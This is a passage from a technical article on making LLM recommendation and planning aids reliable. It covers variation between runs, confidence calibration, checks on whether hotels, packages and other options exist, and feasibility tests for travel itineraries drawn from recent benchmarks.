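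Requiring the whole list to match is an even stricter test. In a study by the company SparkToro and a startup that tracks AI answers, described in Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, ChatGPT and Google's AI search features had less than a 1 in 100 chance of returning the same list of brands twice, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning it in the same order. How often a brand appeared was more consistent than its position. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* gives an example of brands appearing consistently. In each of two sets of six runs in Estonian, Merit Aktiva appeared in all six runs and SimplBooks in five.

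A developer may also want to know how many runs it takes to find most of the options a model will suggest. Suppose there are n runs and option j appears in f_j of them. The average number of different options in k runs chosen at random is

A(k) = Σ_j [1 − C(n − f_j, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the chance that all k runs miss option j.

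Suppose a model lists five hotels in each of five runs and names nine different hotels, which appear in 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 of the runs. One run contains 5 different hotels, two runs combined contain 6.7 on average, three contain 7.7, four contain 8.4 and all five contain 9. The fifth run adds 0.6 hotels on average, which is the number of hotels that appeared only once (3) divided by the number of runs (5). A large number of options that have appeared only once suggests that more runs would produce new ones.

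*Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (Żatuchin, 2026) applied this formula to 50 buying questions, each sent 15 times to each of six models. Depending on the model, a typical answer named between 62 and 77 per cent of the organisations that five answers would name. Ten answers named between 93 and 95 per cent of the organisations in all 15, though a different way of recognising names lowered the bottom of that range to just under 90 per cent. For most questions, some organisations appeared only once, so even 15 runs had probably missed some. Żatuchin counted every mention, including negative ones, and warns that the results do not give a general rule for when to stop.

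### Useful variety and unstable advice

None of these measures shows whether the variation does any harm. The traveller loses nothing if the best hotel on each list suits her equally well, so she can compare how well those two hotels suit her (max u(x) for x in L₁ and max u(x) for x in L₂). Two lists may share four of their five hotels, but if only one list includes a hotel with a step-free entrance, a wheelchair user needs that list.

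Someone who is still collecting ideas can use the variation by running the request several times and merging the lists. The merged list will need more checking, because it also includes the invented options from every run. Variation is a more serious problem when the model recommends one course of action, because a patient who asks twice whether to have an operation cannot follow two conflicting answers. If the facts in the prompt stay the same, the recommendation should switch only between options that are about equally good.

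Confident wording can hide this kind of instability. In the shopping study, 79 per cent of ChatGPT's answers that recommended products included wording of personal preference, such as "my pick would be". The figure was 7 per cent for Gemini and 2 per cent for AI Overviews, although both repeated their recommendations more consistently than ChatGPT. For 27 to 40 per cent of the questions, depending on the service, at least one of the three answers named a best product and at least one did not.

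### Stated confidence

A decision aid could hide invented options if models gave them low confidence and gave real ones high confidence. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, tested whether Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 do this. Each model received the last 30 films, toys or local businesses a person had interacted with, recommended ten more, and rated its confidence in each from 0 to 100. The models could not look anything up. The test used about 300 people for each of the three catalogues.

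Mean confidence stayed between 67 and 86 across the twelve combinations of model and catalogue. The catalogue-hit rate (the share of recommendations that match a catalogue entry) ranged from 39.0 to 99.4 per cent, and was lowest for toys and highest for films. Confidence depended mainly on the model, averaging about 73 for Claude and about 85 for Mistral, while the hit rate depended mainly on the catalogue. All four models were therefore too cautious about films and too confident about toys.

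Two measures describe such errors. Expected calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and hit rate across groups of recommendations with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence from 0 to 1 and y is 1 if the option exists and 0 if it does not. A model that gives every hotel a confidence of 0.8 has a calibration error of zero if 80 per cent of its hotels exist, but its ratings are useless for finding the other 20 per cent. Its Brier score is 0.16, whereas ratings of 1 for every real hotel and 0 for every invented one would score 0.

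Ravikumar also compared people whose next toy was popular with people whose next toy was more obscure. Mistral's hit rate was 52.1 per cent for the popular toys and 28.2 per cent for the obscure ones, but its mean confidence hardly changed, so the calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.59. Ravikumar attributes this to the models rating how good each recommendation was, rather than how likely it was to be in the catalogue. This is plausible, since a model could reasonably give a high rating to a toy that doesn't exist if it would suit the child's interests.

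### Conformal abstention

A developer who wants to hide options with low confidence has to decide where to draw the line. Conformal abstention sets the line using past cases with known answers. In Ravikumar's version it works as follows:

1. The developer collects n recommendations that are known to be in the catalogue and gives each a score of 1 − c, so that low confidence means a high score.
2. The developer chooses α, the share of real options that the system may wrongly hide, such as 0.10.
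3. The developer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit.
4. The system shows a new option only if its score is no higher than the limit.

With 99 known hotels and α = 0.10, the limit is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.30, the system shows hotels with a confidence of at least 0.70. As long as new requests resemble the earlier ones, it will show a real hotel at least 90 per cent of the time on average.

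This guarantee covers only the real options. Suppose a model proposes 50 real hotels and 50 invented ones, with the same spread of confidence for both. The filter keeps about 45 of each, so half of the remaining list is still invented. If only a fifth of the invented hotels reached the limit, the filter would keep about 45 real hotels and 10 invented ones, and the invented share would fall to 18 per cent. The method's value therefore depends on how well the model's confidence separates real options from invented ones.

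In Ravikumar's data, the model's stated confidence barely separated invented options from real ones. Ravikumar tried four values of α, from 0.05 to 0.20, on all twelve combinations. The largest drop in the hallucination rate was 1.65 percentage points, and the median was 0.02. In 18 of the 48 cases, the filtered list contained a higher share of invented options than the original. The procedure could still work well with a more informative signal than stated confidence.

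Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. When Ravikumar reworded it to tie the request to the catalogue of local businesses, Llama's out-of-catalogue rate fell from 12.9 to 1.5 per cent, and its mean confidence rose from 75.4 to 85.6. Claude's hit rate also rose, to 91.1 per cent, but its confidence fell from 67.2 to 53.0, so its confidence ratings became less accurate.

The new prompt changed which businesses the models recommended, so the result is evidence for better prompting, not better filtering. The test covered two models and one catalogue, and the same wording may help less elsewhere. A higher hit rate also doesn't mean the businesses suited people better, because a model could avoid inventing businesses by naming only famous restaurants. A developer can try a prompt of this kind in an afternoon, and should measure its effect against the actual catalogue.

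### Agreement between answers

Instead of asking for a confidence rating, a decision aid can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. In self-consistency, the model works through a question several times and the program takes the most common answer. Semantic entropy, which Ravikumar cites as a possible signal of hallucination and credits to work by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in 2024, measures how widely the answers are spread. The program first groups answers that mean the same thing, usually by checking whether each one implies the other. If p_i is the share of answers in group i, then

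H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Suppose a program asks a model ten times for the name of a village's only guesthouse. If eight answers mean Casa Verde and two mean Pensão Sol, the entropy is 0.72 bits. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 3.32 if all ten differed. Grouping by meaning matters because "Casa Verde" and "the guesthouse is called Casa Verde" are the same answer.

There is good evidence that agreement helps with factual questions. In the SimpleQA test described earlier, Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of abstaining when two answers disagreed removed about 68 per cent of GPT-5's wrong answers and only 14 per cent of its right ones, so the share of right answers among those it gave rose from 53 to 75 per cent. The other three models also improved, with Gemini 3 Pro going from 72 to 87 per cent. Ravikumar's confidence filter, by contrast, could not remove a far larger share of wrong answers than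 of right ones.

But SimpleQA questions have one correct answer, while a request for options usually has many. Ten runs that each name a different good hotel would have high entropy without containing a mistake. It may be better to ask the model a narrow question about each option several times, such as which street Hotel Miramar is on, and see whether the answers agree. Real but obscure hotels would probably fail this test more often than famous ones, so a developer should treat disagreement as a reason to look a hotel up rather than to delete it.

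Answers that agree can also be wrong. After the safeguard, a quarter of GPT-5's answers were still mistaken, although the model had judged that its two attempts agreed. A majority vote favours the model's most common answer, whether or not it is true. If runs are independent and all the mistakes are the same, the majority of five runs is right 84 per cent of the time when each run has a 70 per cent chance of being right, but only 16 per cent of the time when each has a 30 per cent chance. At temperature 0, repeated runs add almost no information, because if the software makes every run identical, an invented hotel will appear each time, just as a real one would.

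Asking a different model is a stronger test, but models learn from much of the same text and can share its errors and gaps. In the drill experiment, all six models, from three companies, left out Craftsman when given the short request. In one test, all five models produced some of the same nonexistent package names. If a guesthouse closed last year but dozens of travel pages still recommend it, ten runs of several models may all recommend it too.

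## Checking that an option exists

A search of an up-to-date inventory will show that a guesthouse has closed, even if many models recommend it. This check needs a complete inventory and a program that can tell when two different names refer to the same thing. Weaknesses in either can lead the check to accept invented options or reject real ones.

### Films, businesses and toys

Ravikumar's experiment on stated confidence also measured the out-of-catalogue rate, which is 100 per cent minus the catalogue-hit rate. The catalogues held 62,423 films, 150,346 local businesses and 890,874 toys.

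| Model | Films | Local businesses | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | 11.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7% | 38.7% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 50.6% |

Ravikumar's explanation is that models reproduce the titles they have memorised and make up the rest. Film titles appear all over the web, while most toy titles appear only on shop pages. The explanation fits the theory that models invent more when the facts are rare, although the experiment did not test the explanation directly.

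An option outside the catalogue may still exist. The business data cover only some regions and the toy data date from 2023, so a real restaurant in another city or a newer toy would count as missing. This matters to a traveller, who could stay in a hotel that one booking site doesn't list, but not to a shop that can sell only what it stocks.

### Deciding whether two names match

The choice of matcher, the program that checks whether a title is in the catalogue, can change the measured rate far more than the choice of model. The strictest kind looks for identical text. Even when it ignored differences such as accents, it found only 49.6 per cent of the items that a human annotator had found in the catalogue, because models often write a title slightly differently.

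Developers tend to use fuzzy matching, which accepts a name that is similar enough to a listed one. One common method, the token-set rule, gives a perfect score if one name contains all the words of the other. If an inventory lists "Hotel Central", this rule will accept an invented "Hotel Central Garden Palace". The token-sort rule puts each name's words in alphabetical order and compares the whole strings, so the extra words count against a match. But it also rejects some real options, such as *Se7en* for a film that the catalogue lists as "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)".

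When Ravikumar ran the token-set rule over the whole toy catalogue, it matched 93.8 per cent of a sample of recommendations, while the annotator matched 48.9 per cent. The out-of-catalogue rate for the same answers is therefore about 6 per cent by the rule and 51 per cent by the annotator. Ravikumar reports that other plausible pairs of matchers give rates that differ by more than a factor of ten.

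Ravikumar labelled 201 recommendations by hand to choose between matchers. The annotator saw each title next to eight similar catalogue entries and marked the one, if any, that was the same item. In an earlier round, the matcher under test had picked the entries to show, so the annotator could not notice an item that the matcher had missed. Ravikumar threw those labels away and used a separate search to find the eight entries.

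Researchers often compare matchers by their F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of accepted titles that are in the catalogue and R is the share of titles in the catalogue that the matcher accepts. Ravikumar instead used net bias, the number of wrong acceptances minus the number of wrong rejections, divided by the number of items.

| Matcher | F1 | Net bias, all items | Net bias, toys |
|---|---|---|---|
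| Accept every title | 0.782 | +35.8 points | +52.6 points |
| Identical text | 0.656 | −31.3 points | −42.3 points |
| Token-set rule | 0.857 | +14.4 points | +28.2 points |
| Token-sort rule | 0.755 | −22.9 points | −37.2 points |
| LLM judge | 0.904 | −4.0 points | −1.3 points |

The first row shows the problem with F1. A program that accepts everything would always report an out-of-catalogue rate of zero, yet it has a higher F1 than the token-sort rule. Ravikumar adopted an LLM judge, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the title and the eight entries and picks the matching entry or none.

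The judge wrongly accepted 8 items and wrongly rejected 16, so its net bias is (8 − 16)/201, or −4.0 points. Because these errors partly cancel out, the judge is better at estimating a rate than at classifying a single item. It misjudged about 12 per cent of all items and about 22 per cent of toys. Using the human labels as well, Ravikumar estimates the overall out-of-catalogue rate at 51.1 per cent for toys (range 41.5 to 60.7), 11.0 per cent for businesses (8.4 to 17.0) and 1.2 per cent for films (0.6 to 7.2). All the labels came from one annotator, and someone else might draw the line between two similar toys differently.

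A developer who has measured a matcher's errors can also correct for them. Let a be the share of real options that the matcher accepts, b the share of missing ones that it wrongly accepts, and r the share of all options that it accepts. The true share of real options is then

(r − b)/(a − b)

For example, if a matcher accepts 90 per cent of real hotels, 20 per cent of invented ones and 69 per cent of a new list, the true share of real hotels on that list is (0.69 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 70 per cent. The correction needs many labelled examples of both real and invented options. Ravikumar had only three labelled films that were missing from the catalogue, and the corrected out-of-catalogue rates for three of the four models were below zero.

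### Names and numbers

In *SRBench*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that eight LLMs recommended nonexistent films, beauty products and local businesses at much lower rates. They tested each model with a long history of a person's choices and with only the last five, and 36 of the 48 rates were below 1 per cent. With the long history, GPT-4.1 recommended a nonexistent business only 0.15 per cent of the time, although the business catalogue was the same size as Ravikumar's.

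The difference lies in what the models had to write. Ravikumar asked for titles, while the SRBench prompt asked for whole numbers between 1 and the number of items in the catalogue. Almost any number in that range belongs to a real item, so a program picking numbers at random would also score close to zero. The prompt described only the items in the person's history, so a model had little way of knowing what any other number stood for.

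Even so, some models broke the rule. Claude Sonnet 4 gave invalid numbers for 17.52 per cent of its business recommendations with the long history, but only 0.06 per cent with five items. For GLM-3-turbo, 16.58 per cent of beauty recommendations were invalid with five items. The benchmark doesn't explain these high rates. Anyone comparing published rates should first check whether the models wrote names or numbers.

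### Software packages

Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, by name from public catalogues called registries. A registry lists every package that the install command can install by default, so it is easier to check that a package exists than that a hotel does.

In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open models, which anyone can download. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov gave the same requests to five newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The models produced 199,840 answers, according to version 4 of the paper, from November 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of package mentions were of packages that did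 not exist at the time.

Open models have changed the most. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.8 per cent. The best models' rate has hardly changed, from 3.59 per cent in 2024 to 3.63 per cent. The newer models' true rates may be somewhat higher, because the requests have been public since January 2025 and these models may have trained on them.

Small models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to list packages for tasks in four programming languages. On average, 29.7 per cent of the packages listed did not exist. The task was different from Churilov's, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a developer who runs a small model should not expect a rate as low as 4 or 5 per cent.

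A model's ranking also depends on whether the rate is calculated per package mention or per answer. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mention (5.02 per cent) but the lowest per answer (2.15 per cent), largely because it gave no usable code for 31.5 per cent of the requests. A reader of a list of options may care most about the chance that at least one is invented. If each option independently has a 4 per cent chance of being invented, a list of ten has a 34 per cent chance of containing at least one invented option.

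All five models invented the same 104 names. These make up fewer than 5 per cent of the 2,282 different invented names, but about 42 per cent of all mentions of invented names. A developer who records every name that fails a check would therefore see many of them again. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned the same informal names from the same tutorials or apply the same naming habits too widely.

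Both studies also found that a check can count correct answers as mistakes. In Python, the name used in code can differ from the name used to install the package. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some of these correct names as invented and also used out-of-date package lists. Fixing these and some smaller problems lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth. Djire and colleagues point out that the registry doesn't include Python's standard library, the modules that come with the language. Treating those modules as invented raised the measured rate by up to 9.4 percentage points.

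### Giving the model real options

The most direct way to prevent invented options is to give the model a list of real ones. For example, a hotel-booking program can number the hotels in its inventory, put the list in the prompt and ask the model for the numbers of the best five. It then rejects any number that isn't on the list and shows the traveller the matching names from the inventory.

This works best when the list is short. A list of fifty hotels takes up little space, but 150,346 business names at about five tokens each would need around 750,000 tokens, which is too much for many models and expensive for the rest. SRBench suggests that models can usually follow the format. GPT-4.1 returned a usable answer in 998 of 1,000 attempts with detailed instructions, compared with 712 with a shorter prompt. But neither Li and colleagues nor Ravikumar tested a short list that put names next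 to the numbers.

A candidate list creates problems of its own. The model may describe one hotel but give the number of another, so the traveller gets a real hotel with the wrong reasons for choosing it. The model also can't suggest anything missing from the list. If the list covers only hotels, the traveller won't hear about a suitable guesthouse.

If the catalogue is large, the program can search it first and give the model only the closest matches. Djire and colleagues tried this with five packages per request, and the average rate of nonexistent packages fell from 29.7 to 18.1 per cent. The effect depended heavily on the programming language.

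| Language | Average change in nonexistent packages |
|---|---|
| Rust | −24.9 points |
| Ruby | −23.4 points |
| Python | −10.7 points |
| JavaScript | +12.7 points |

Retrieval made seven of the eight models worse at JavaScript. The researchers suspect a problem with the search index or its settings, and advise developers to check both before relying on them. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on Python and found smaller effects. Retrieval cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate from 8.39 to 5.77 per cent, but Qwen2.5-Coder's rose from 3.25 to 3.33 per cent. Retrieval also made answers take 10 to 70 per cent longer.

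A model could invent fewer names without making better suggestions, for example by recommending the same famous package every time or returning nothing, so Djire and colleagues also measured usefulness. For each task, they built a reference set from the package that had inspired the task and the packages with the most similar descriptions. They combined precision (the share of suggestions in the set) with recall (the share of the set that the model suggested) using the F1 formula, with an empty answer scoring zero. If a model suggests three packages, and one of them is among the five in the reference set, its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/5 and its score is 0.25.

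With a reference set of ten, average precision was only about 15 per cent. This looks very poor, although similar descriptions are only a rough guide to what would suit the task. Having the model always choose the most probable token gave the best average balance between validity and usefulness, but it lowered the rate of nonexistent packages only to 25.6 per cent. Retrieval prevented more inventions.

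### Matching afterwards

Another approach is to let the model write freely and then find the catalogue entry closest to each name. If the similarity is above a threshold, the program shows that entry; otherwise it drops the option. A text rule costs almost nothing to run. An LLM judge costs more, but Ravikumar paid only about $12 for 18,833 decisions.

A program that accepts approximate matches can silently replace an invented option with a real one that has a similar name. In Ravikumar's sample, the annotator found that 41 toys were missing from the catalogue, and the token-set rule accepted 27 of them. The problem grows with the size of the catalogue. The two registries in Churilov's study hold about 4.2 million and 857,000 names. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 81 are within two single-character changes of a real package, so a program that accepts the nearest name will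 usually find one, whether or not that package does the right job.

Suppose a model recommends an invented "Hotel Miramar" at €95 with a step-free entrance, and the inventory contains a "Hotel Miramar Sul". If the checking program changes only the name, the traveller will see a real hotel with an invented price and an invented claim about its entrance. A safer program would take every detail from the inventory, tell the traveller about the substitution and check the new hotel against her request. If it finds several close matches, it can ask her which one she means.

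### Constrained decoding

A program can also stop the model from writing an invalid name in the first place. This is called constrained decoding. The program stores all the names in the catalogue in a prefix tree, where names that begin with the same tokens share a path. With three hotels (Casa Verde, Hotel Sol and Hotel Sol Mar) and one token per word, the tree looks like this:

```
start
├── Casa ─── Verde ─── (end)
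└── Hotel ── Sol ──┬── (end)
                   └── Mar ─── (end)
```

The program follows the tree as the model writes:

1. At the start of a name, it allows only "Casa" or "Hotel" and gives every other token a probability of zero.
2. After "Hotel", it allows only "Sol".
3. After "Hotel Sol", the name can end, because it is complete, or continue with "Mar".
4. When the name ends, the model goes back to writing normally.

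If A is the set of tokens that the tree allows and p(v) is the model's original probability for token v, the new probability of each allowed token is

p(v) / Σ_{w ∈ A} p(w)

Liu and colleagues built a system of this kind from a list of 706,618 Python packages. On one set of test requests, it reduced the rate of nonexistent packages in installation commands from between 3.25 and 8.39 per cent to zero for all five models. Answers took between 7 and 28 per cent longer. Preparing the list takes several seconds, but the program can save and reuse the result. Extra training on correct examples left rates of 2.66 and 10.27 per cent for two of the models on another set of requests. Asking the models to check their own answers helped only somewhat.

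The guarantee covers only installation commands, because the system avoids interfering with ordinary text, so a model could still mention a nonexistent package in its explanation. Until someone updates the tree of allowed packages, the model also cannot write a command for a newly registered package and can still write one for a package that has been removed. The developer also needs control over how the model chooses tokens, which hosted services may not provide.

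Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, ran the same trained model with and without a prefix tree to recommend films from a catalogue of 3,883. The tree reduced the rate of out-of-catalogue recommendations from 2.08 per cent to zero, but hardly changed how often the list included the film that the person went on to choose (7.47 per cent without the tree and 7.43 per cent with it). Repeated films rose from 3.12 to 4.86 per cent of recommendations, because the tree does not prevent the model from choosing the same path twice.

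The tree can also make the model favour a name to which it gave a low probability. Suppose the model starts a name with "Hotel" with a probability of 0.6 and "Casa" with 0.1. After "Hotel" it gives the invented "Miramar" 0.95 and "Sol" only 0.01, and after "Casa" it gives "Verde" 0.8. Without the tree, the model would write "Casa Verde" with a probability of 0.08 and a name beginning "Hotel Sol" with a probability of 0.006. With the tree, it writes "Hotel" 86 per cent of the time (0.6/0.7) and must then write "Sol". Casa Verde appears only 14 per cent of the time, although it was 13 times as likely as the Sol hotels without the tree.

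This happens because the program checks one token at a time, and the model has already chosen "Hotel" before the tree rules out "Miramar". The format of names in a catalogue may therefore affect the recommendations. Goksu and colleagues compared titles such as "The Matrix" with the catalogue's original form, "Matrix, The". When titles were written like "The Matrix", 18.4 per cent of the films started with the same token. In the original form, no more than 1.8 per cent did, and the share of lists that included the right film rose from 10.67 to 12.47 per cent. The title format also changed in the model's training data, so the tree may explain only part of this increase.

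As with matching afterwards, the reader can't tell that the model would otherwise have invented a hotel. A developer can reduce the problem by adding a path for "no suitable hotel" to the tree. Without that path, the model has to name one of the three hotels whenever it starts a name, even if none suits the traveller.

### Live lookup

The last method looks up each name in the registry or inventory after the model has written it. This avoids relying on an old copy and works with any model, but every option needs a network request and the service must be available.

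Churilov's procedure looked up each name in two ways and repeated both lookups at least 12 hours later. It counted a name as missing only if all four lookups returned "not found", and it counted anything unclear, such as a server error or a disagreement, as unknown. The check took 14,821 requests, at no more than one per second to each server. A decision aid could hardly keep a traveller waiting 12 hours, but it can still separate "not found" from "no answer". Treating a timeout as proof that a hotel doesn't exist would remove good options whenever the service is slow.

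When a name fails the check, asking the model again often doesn't help. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports a small study of 300 coding requests, about a third of which were designed to provoke invented names. The study's check combined a live lookup with a test for suspicious packages. A small Llama model's first answer failed on 114 requests, and retrying fixed 28 of them. A larger Llama model then fixed 14 of the 85 failures it received. The researchers recommend a backup model from a different family, since related models often make the same mistakes.

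Leaving the failed name in the conversation may also be unwise. When Djire and colleagues put invented package names in their requests, the rate of nonexistent packages rose by up to 45 percentage points. Dropping the option and telling the user that the list is shorter avoids this risk and is simpler than asking the model for a replacement.

### Existence and safety

A package can exist and still be dangerous. Anyone with an email address can add a package to the two registries that Churilov studied, and nobody reviews a first upload. If someone registers a name that models tend to invent and uploads harmful code under it, the package will pass a lookup. Constrained decoding will also allow it once the developer updates the list.

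Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1 per cent) had entered the registries within roughly six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, and the registry later removed it. Most of the others looked ordinary, but Churilov did not inspect their contents. Some may come from researchers or defenders who reserved the names to protect people. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

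The list of 104 shared names became public by accident in April 2026, so the study could test whether publication attracts new registrations. New registrations appeared for 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1 per cent of each group. But the groups were small, and the study could reliably detect only a rise from 1 per cent to at least about 10.5 per cent.

Raj and Sahu found that existing packages make up a much larger part of the problem. Their system flagged 179 package suggestions, and about half named packages already in the registry, so a plain lookup would have accepted them. Some of these packages may have been harmless but neglected, because the system relied mainly on how many people maintained a package and whether it linked to a public code page.

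*Importing Phantoms* (2025) proposes that developers check each package name against a list of packages that existed before the model's training ended. A package registered later will fail, even though it now exists, because the model could not have learned about it from its training text. The check also rejects genuine new packages, which matters most when the model can find them by searching the web. It does not catch harmful packages that were already on the list.

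For important software, a shorter list of reviewed packages is safer than the whole registry, though it takes work to maintain and leaves out useful options. The same choice arises for decision aids in other fields if anyone can add an entry to their catalogue. For example, a booking site that doesn't check new listings may include a flat that doesn't exist, and a lookup there would still find it.

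## Checking that an option can be carried out

An itinerary may be impossible to carry out even if every hotel, flight and museum in it exists. The museum may close before the traveller arrives, or the trip may cost more than she has. The best evidence on checking whether plans can be carried out comes from travel, where a program can test budgets, opening hours and travel times exactly.

### Turning a requirement into a test

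*ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats a travel request as a constraint satisfaction problem, a standard form in computer science with three parts. The variables are the decisions to make, such as where to have lunch on the first day. Each variable's domain is the set of values it could take, such as the restaurants a search found in that city. The constraints define which combinations of values are acceptable. A plan gives every variable a value, and it is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints.

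A program that checks plans in this way goes through six steps:

1. It extracts the constraints from the request. Some are explicit, such as "under €200". Others go without saying, such as the need to get home again.
2. It expresses each constraint as a rule that a computer can evaluate.
3. It fetches the facts that the rules need, such as prices and opening hours.
4. It runs the rules on the proposed plan.
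5. It reports which rule failed and by how much.
6. It asks the model for a revised plan and runs all the rules again.

Some constraints appear only in step 3, for example when a hotel's listing requires a stay of at least two nights. ATLAS, a planning system with several LLM agents, uses one of them solely to collect constraints from the request and the search results. Without this agent, the share of plans that met all the strict requirements was 14.4 percentage points lower.

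In *WorldTravel*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the timing requirements for a day out as formulas. In the table, s and f are the start and finish times of a visit, and j is the visit after i.

| Requirement in words | Test |
|---|---|
| The visit starts at a bookable time | s_i ∈ R_i, where R_i is the set of free time slots |
| The whole visit falls within opening hours | [s_i, f_i] ⊆ W_i, where W_i is the opening period |
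| The visit is long enough | f_i − s_i ≥ p_i, where p_i is the minimum length |
| There is time to reach the next place and get in | s_j ≥ f_i + τ_ij + δ_j, where τ_ij is the travel time and δ_j is the time for queues and security |

### A worked itinerary

Suppose the traveller wants a day out from Lisbon for no more than €200, including that night's hotel. The model proposes visiting a museum from 10:00 to 12:00 and then, from 12:30 to 14:00, a palace 40 km away.

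The budget is the easiest thing to check. The museum costs €15, the palace €20, a hire car €45 and the hotel €110, for a total of €190, so the plan is within budget. It also fits the opening hours, because the museum is open from 10:00 to 18:00 and the palace from 9:30 to 14:00.

For travel time, the program can borrow a formula from *TREK*, a benchmark by Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026). The shortest realistic journey over d kilometres, in minutes, is

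t(d) = min( max(45, 15 + d), 180 + 60d/700 )

The program calculates travel time by land at 60 km/h, plus 15 minutes to spare, with a minimum of 45 minutes in total. For flights, it uses a speed of 700 km/h and adds three hours for airports. The plan fails because it leaves only 30 minutes for a 40 km drive to the palace, which takes 55 minutes by this calculation. The program then sends the model a message that the palace visit can't start before 12:55.

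The model moves the palace visit to 12:55–14:25. This leaves enough time for the journey, but the palace closes at 14:00, so the plan now fails the opening-hours test. On its next attempt, the model swaps the two visits, with the palace from 9:30 to 11:00 and the museum from 11:55 to 13:55. This plan passes all three tests at the same cost. Because fixing one fault can cause another, the program has to rerun every test after each revision.

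### How often agents produce workable plans

TREK contains 800 travel requests, of which 533 have a solution and 267 provably do not. Qi and colleagues generated a fictional set of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars in 375 real cities, so that a program can work out exactly what is possible. For every solvable request they supply a plan that gets full marks from their scorer, so an agent's failure on one of these requests can't be put down to the request being impossible. Fifteen people, five of whom work in travel, rated these plans for realism and for whether a traveller could follow them, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5.

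The researchers tested 15 LLM agents, each with up to 15 searches and submissions and free use of the travel-time formula. A plan counted as fully feasible only if it included everything the traveller asked for, named only items in the database, covered all the cities, stayed within budget, respected opening hours and travel times, and suited the kind of traveller. GPT-5.6 produced such a plan for 46.2 per cent of the solvable requests, the median agent for 6.6 per cent and the worst for none. The table shows six of the agents, including the median one, Kimi-K2-Thinking.

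| Agent | Fully feasible | All items exist | Travel times work | Suits the traveller | Impossible request refused for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2% | 94.9% | 86.7% | 46.3% | 97.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17.1% | 92.9% | 49.3% | 26.9% | 93.6% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 6.6% | 86.9% | 31.5% | 25.1% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.9% | 94.6% | 14.6% | 22.7% | 91.0% |
| Nova-2-Lite | 2.6% | 77.5% | 23.3% | 11.0% | 28.8% |
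| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.4% | 60.0% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 23.2% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost as good as GPT-5.6 at naming only existing items, but it rarely left enough time to travel between them. A decision aid that checks only whether the named items exist would therefore pass nearly all of DeepSeek-V3.2's plans. Nova-Pro failed the existence check on one trip because it included Hagia Sophia, a real building in Istanbul that is not in TREK's fictional database.

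The travel-time test separated strong agents from weak ones more than any other. Qwen3-Next-80B looked up the correct journey times for 95.6 per cent of the requests but still failed the test on 93.8 per cent, because the timetables it built did not allow for them.

Unmet traveller needs caused most of GPT-5.6's failures and were among the two most common causes of failure for all 15 agents. Most requests name one or more kinds of traveller, such as "with pets" or "disabled traveler", and the agent has to work out which facilities to look for in each hotel, attraction and car. A plan fails this test if any of these bookings misses the needs of any kind of traveller named in the request.

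The figure of 46.2 per cent therefore reflects both whether someone could follow the plan and whether it would suit them. A couple can stay in a hotel without a bathtub or a spa, even though TREK would mark it as unsuitable. GPT-5.6 got both opening hours and travel times right for 86.3 per cent of the requests, which is nearer to what a traveller with no special needs could expect. The lower figure is more relevant to a wheelchair user, who needs an accessible room.

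Each agent attempted each request only once, so small differences between agents may be due to chance, but GPT-5.6's lead is far too large for chance to explain. The researchers could not test any Claude models, which were unavailable in their location.

### Tightly linked schedules

WorldTravel, a harder test of timing, has 150 requests for trips in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence, with opening hours and prices taken from official sources. The researchers removed free time slots until each decision strongly limited the others, often leaving only one workable itinerary. The best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.2, produced a feasible plan for 32.67 per cent of the requests. Five people who tried a sample of 30 requests averaged 77.86 per cent.

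Across the models, the average share of feasible plans fell from 36.3 per cent when a plan had to meet six or seven timing constraints to 3.4 per cent when it had to meet ten or eleven. Even GPT-5.2 reached only 13.5 per cent in the latter case. An ordinary holiday leaves more spare time than these tasks, so a traveller who books one museum and keeps the afternoon free should see far fewer infeasible plans.

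A plan can fail because the model has the wrong facts or because it combines the right facts badly, and WorldTravel contains evidence of both. When the models had to read pictures of web pages instead of text, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 19.33 per cent. In another test, on the 30 most tightly linked requests, the researchers gave the models all the opening hours, time slots and journey times in a neat list, but GPT-5.2's rate stayed at 36.67 per cent. A developer who sees infeasible plans should therefore find out which step is failing before paying for better data.

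### When no option fits

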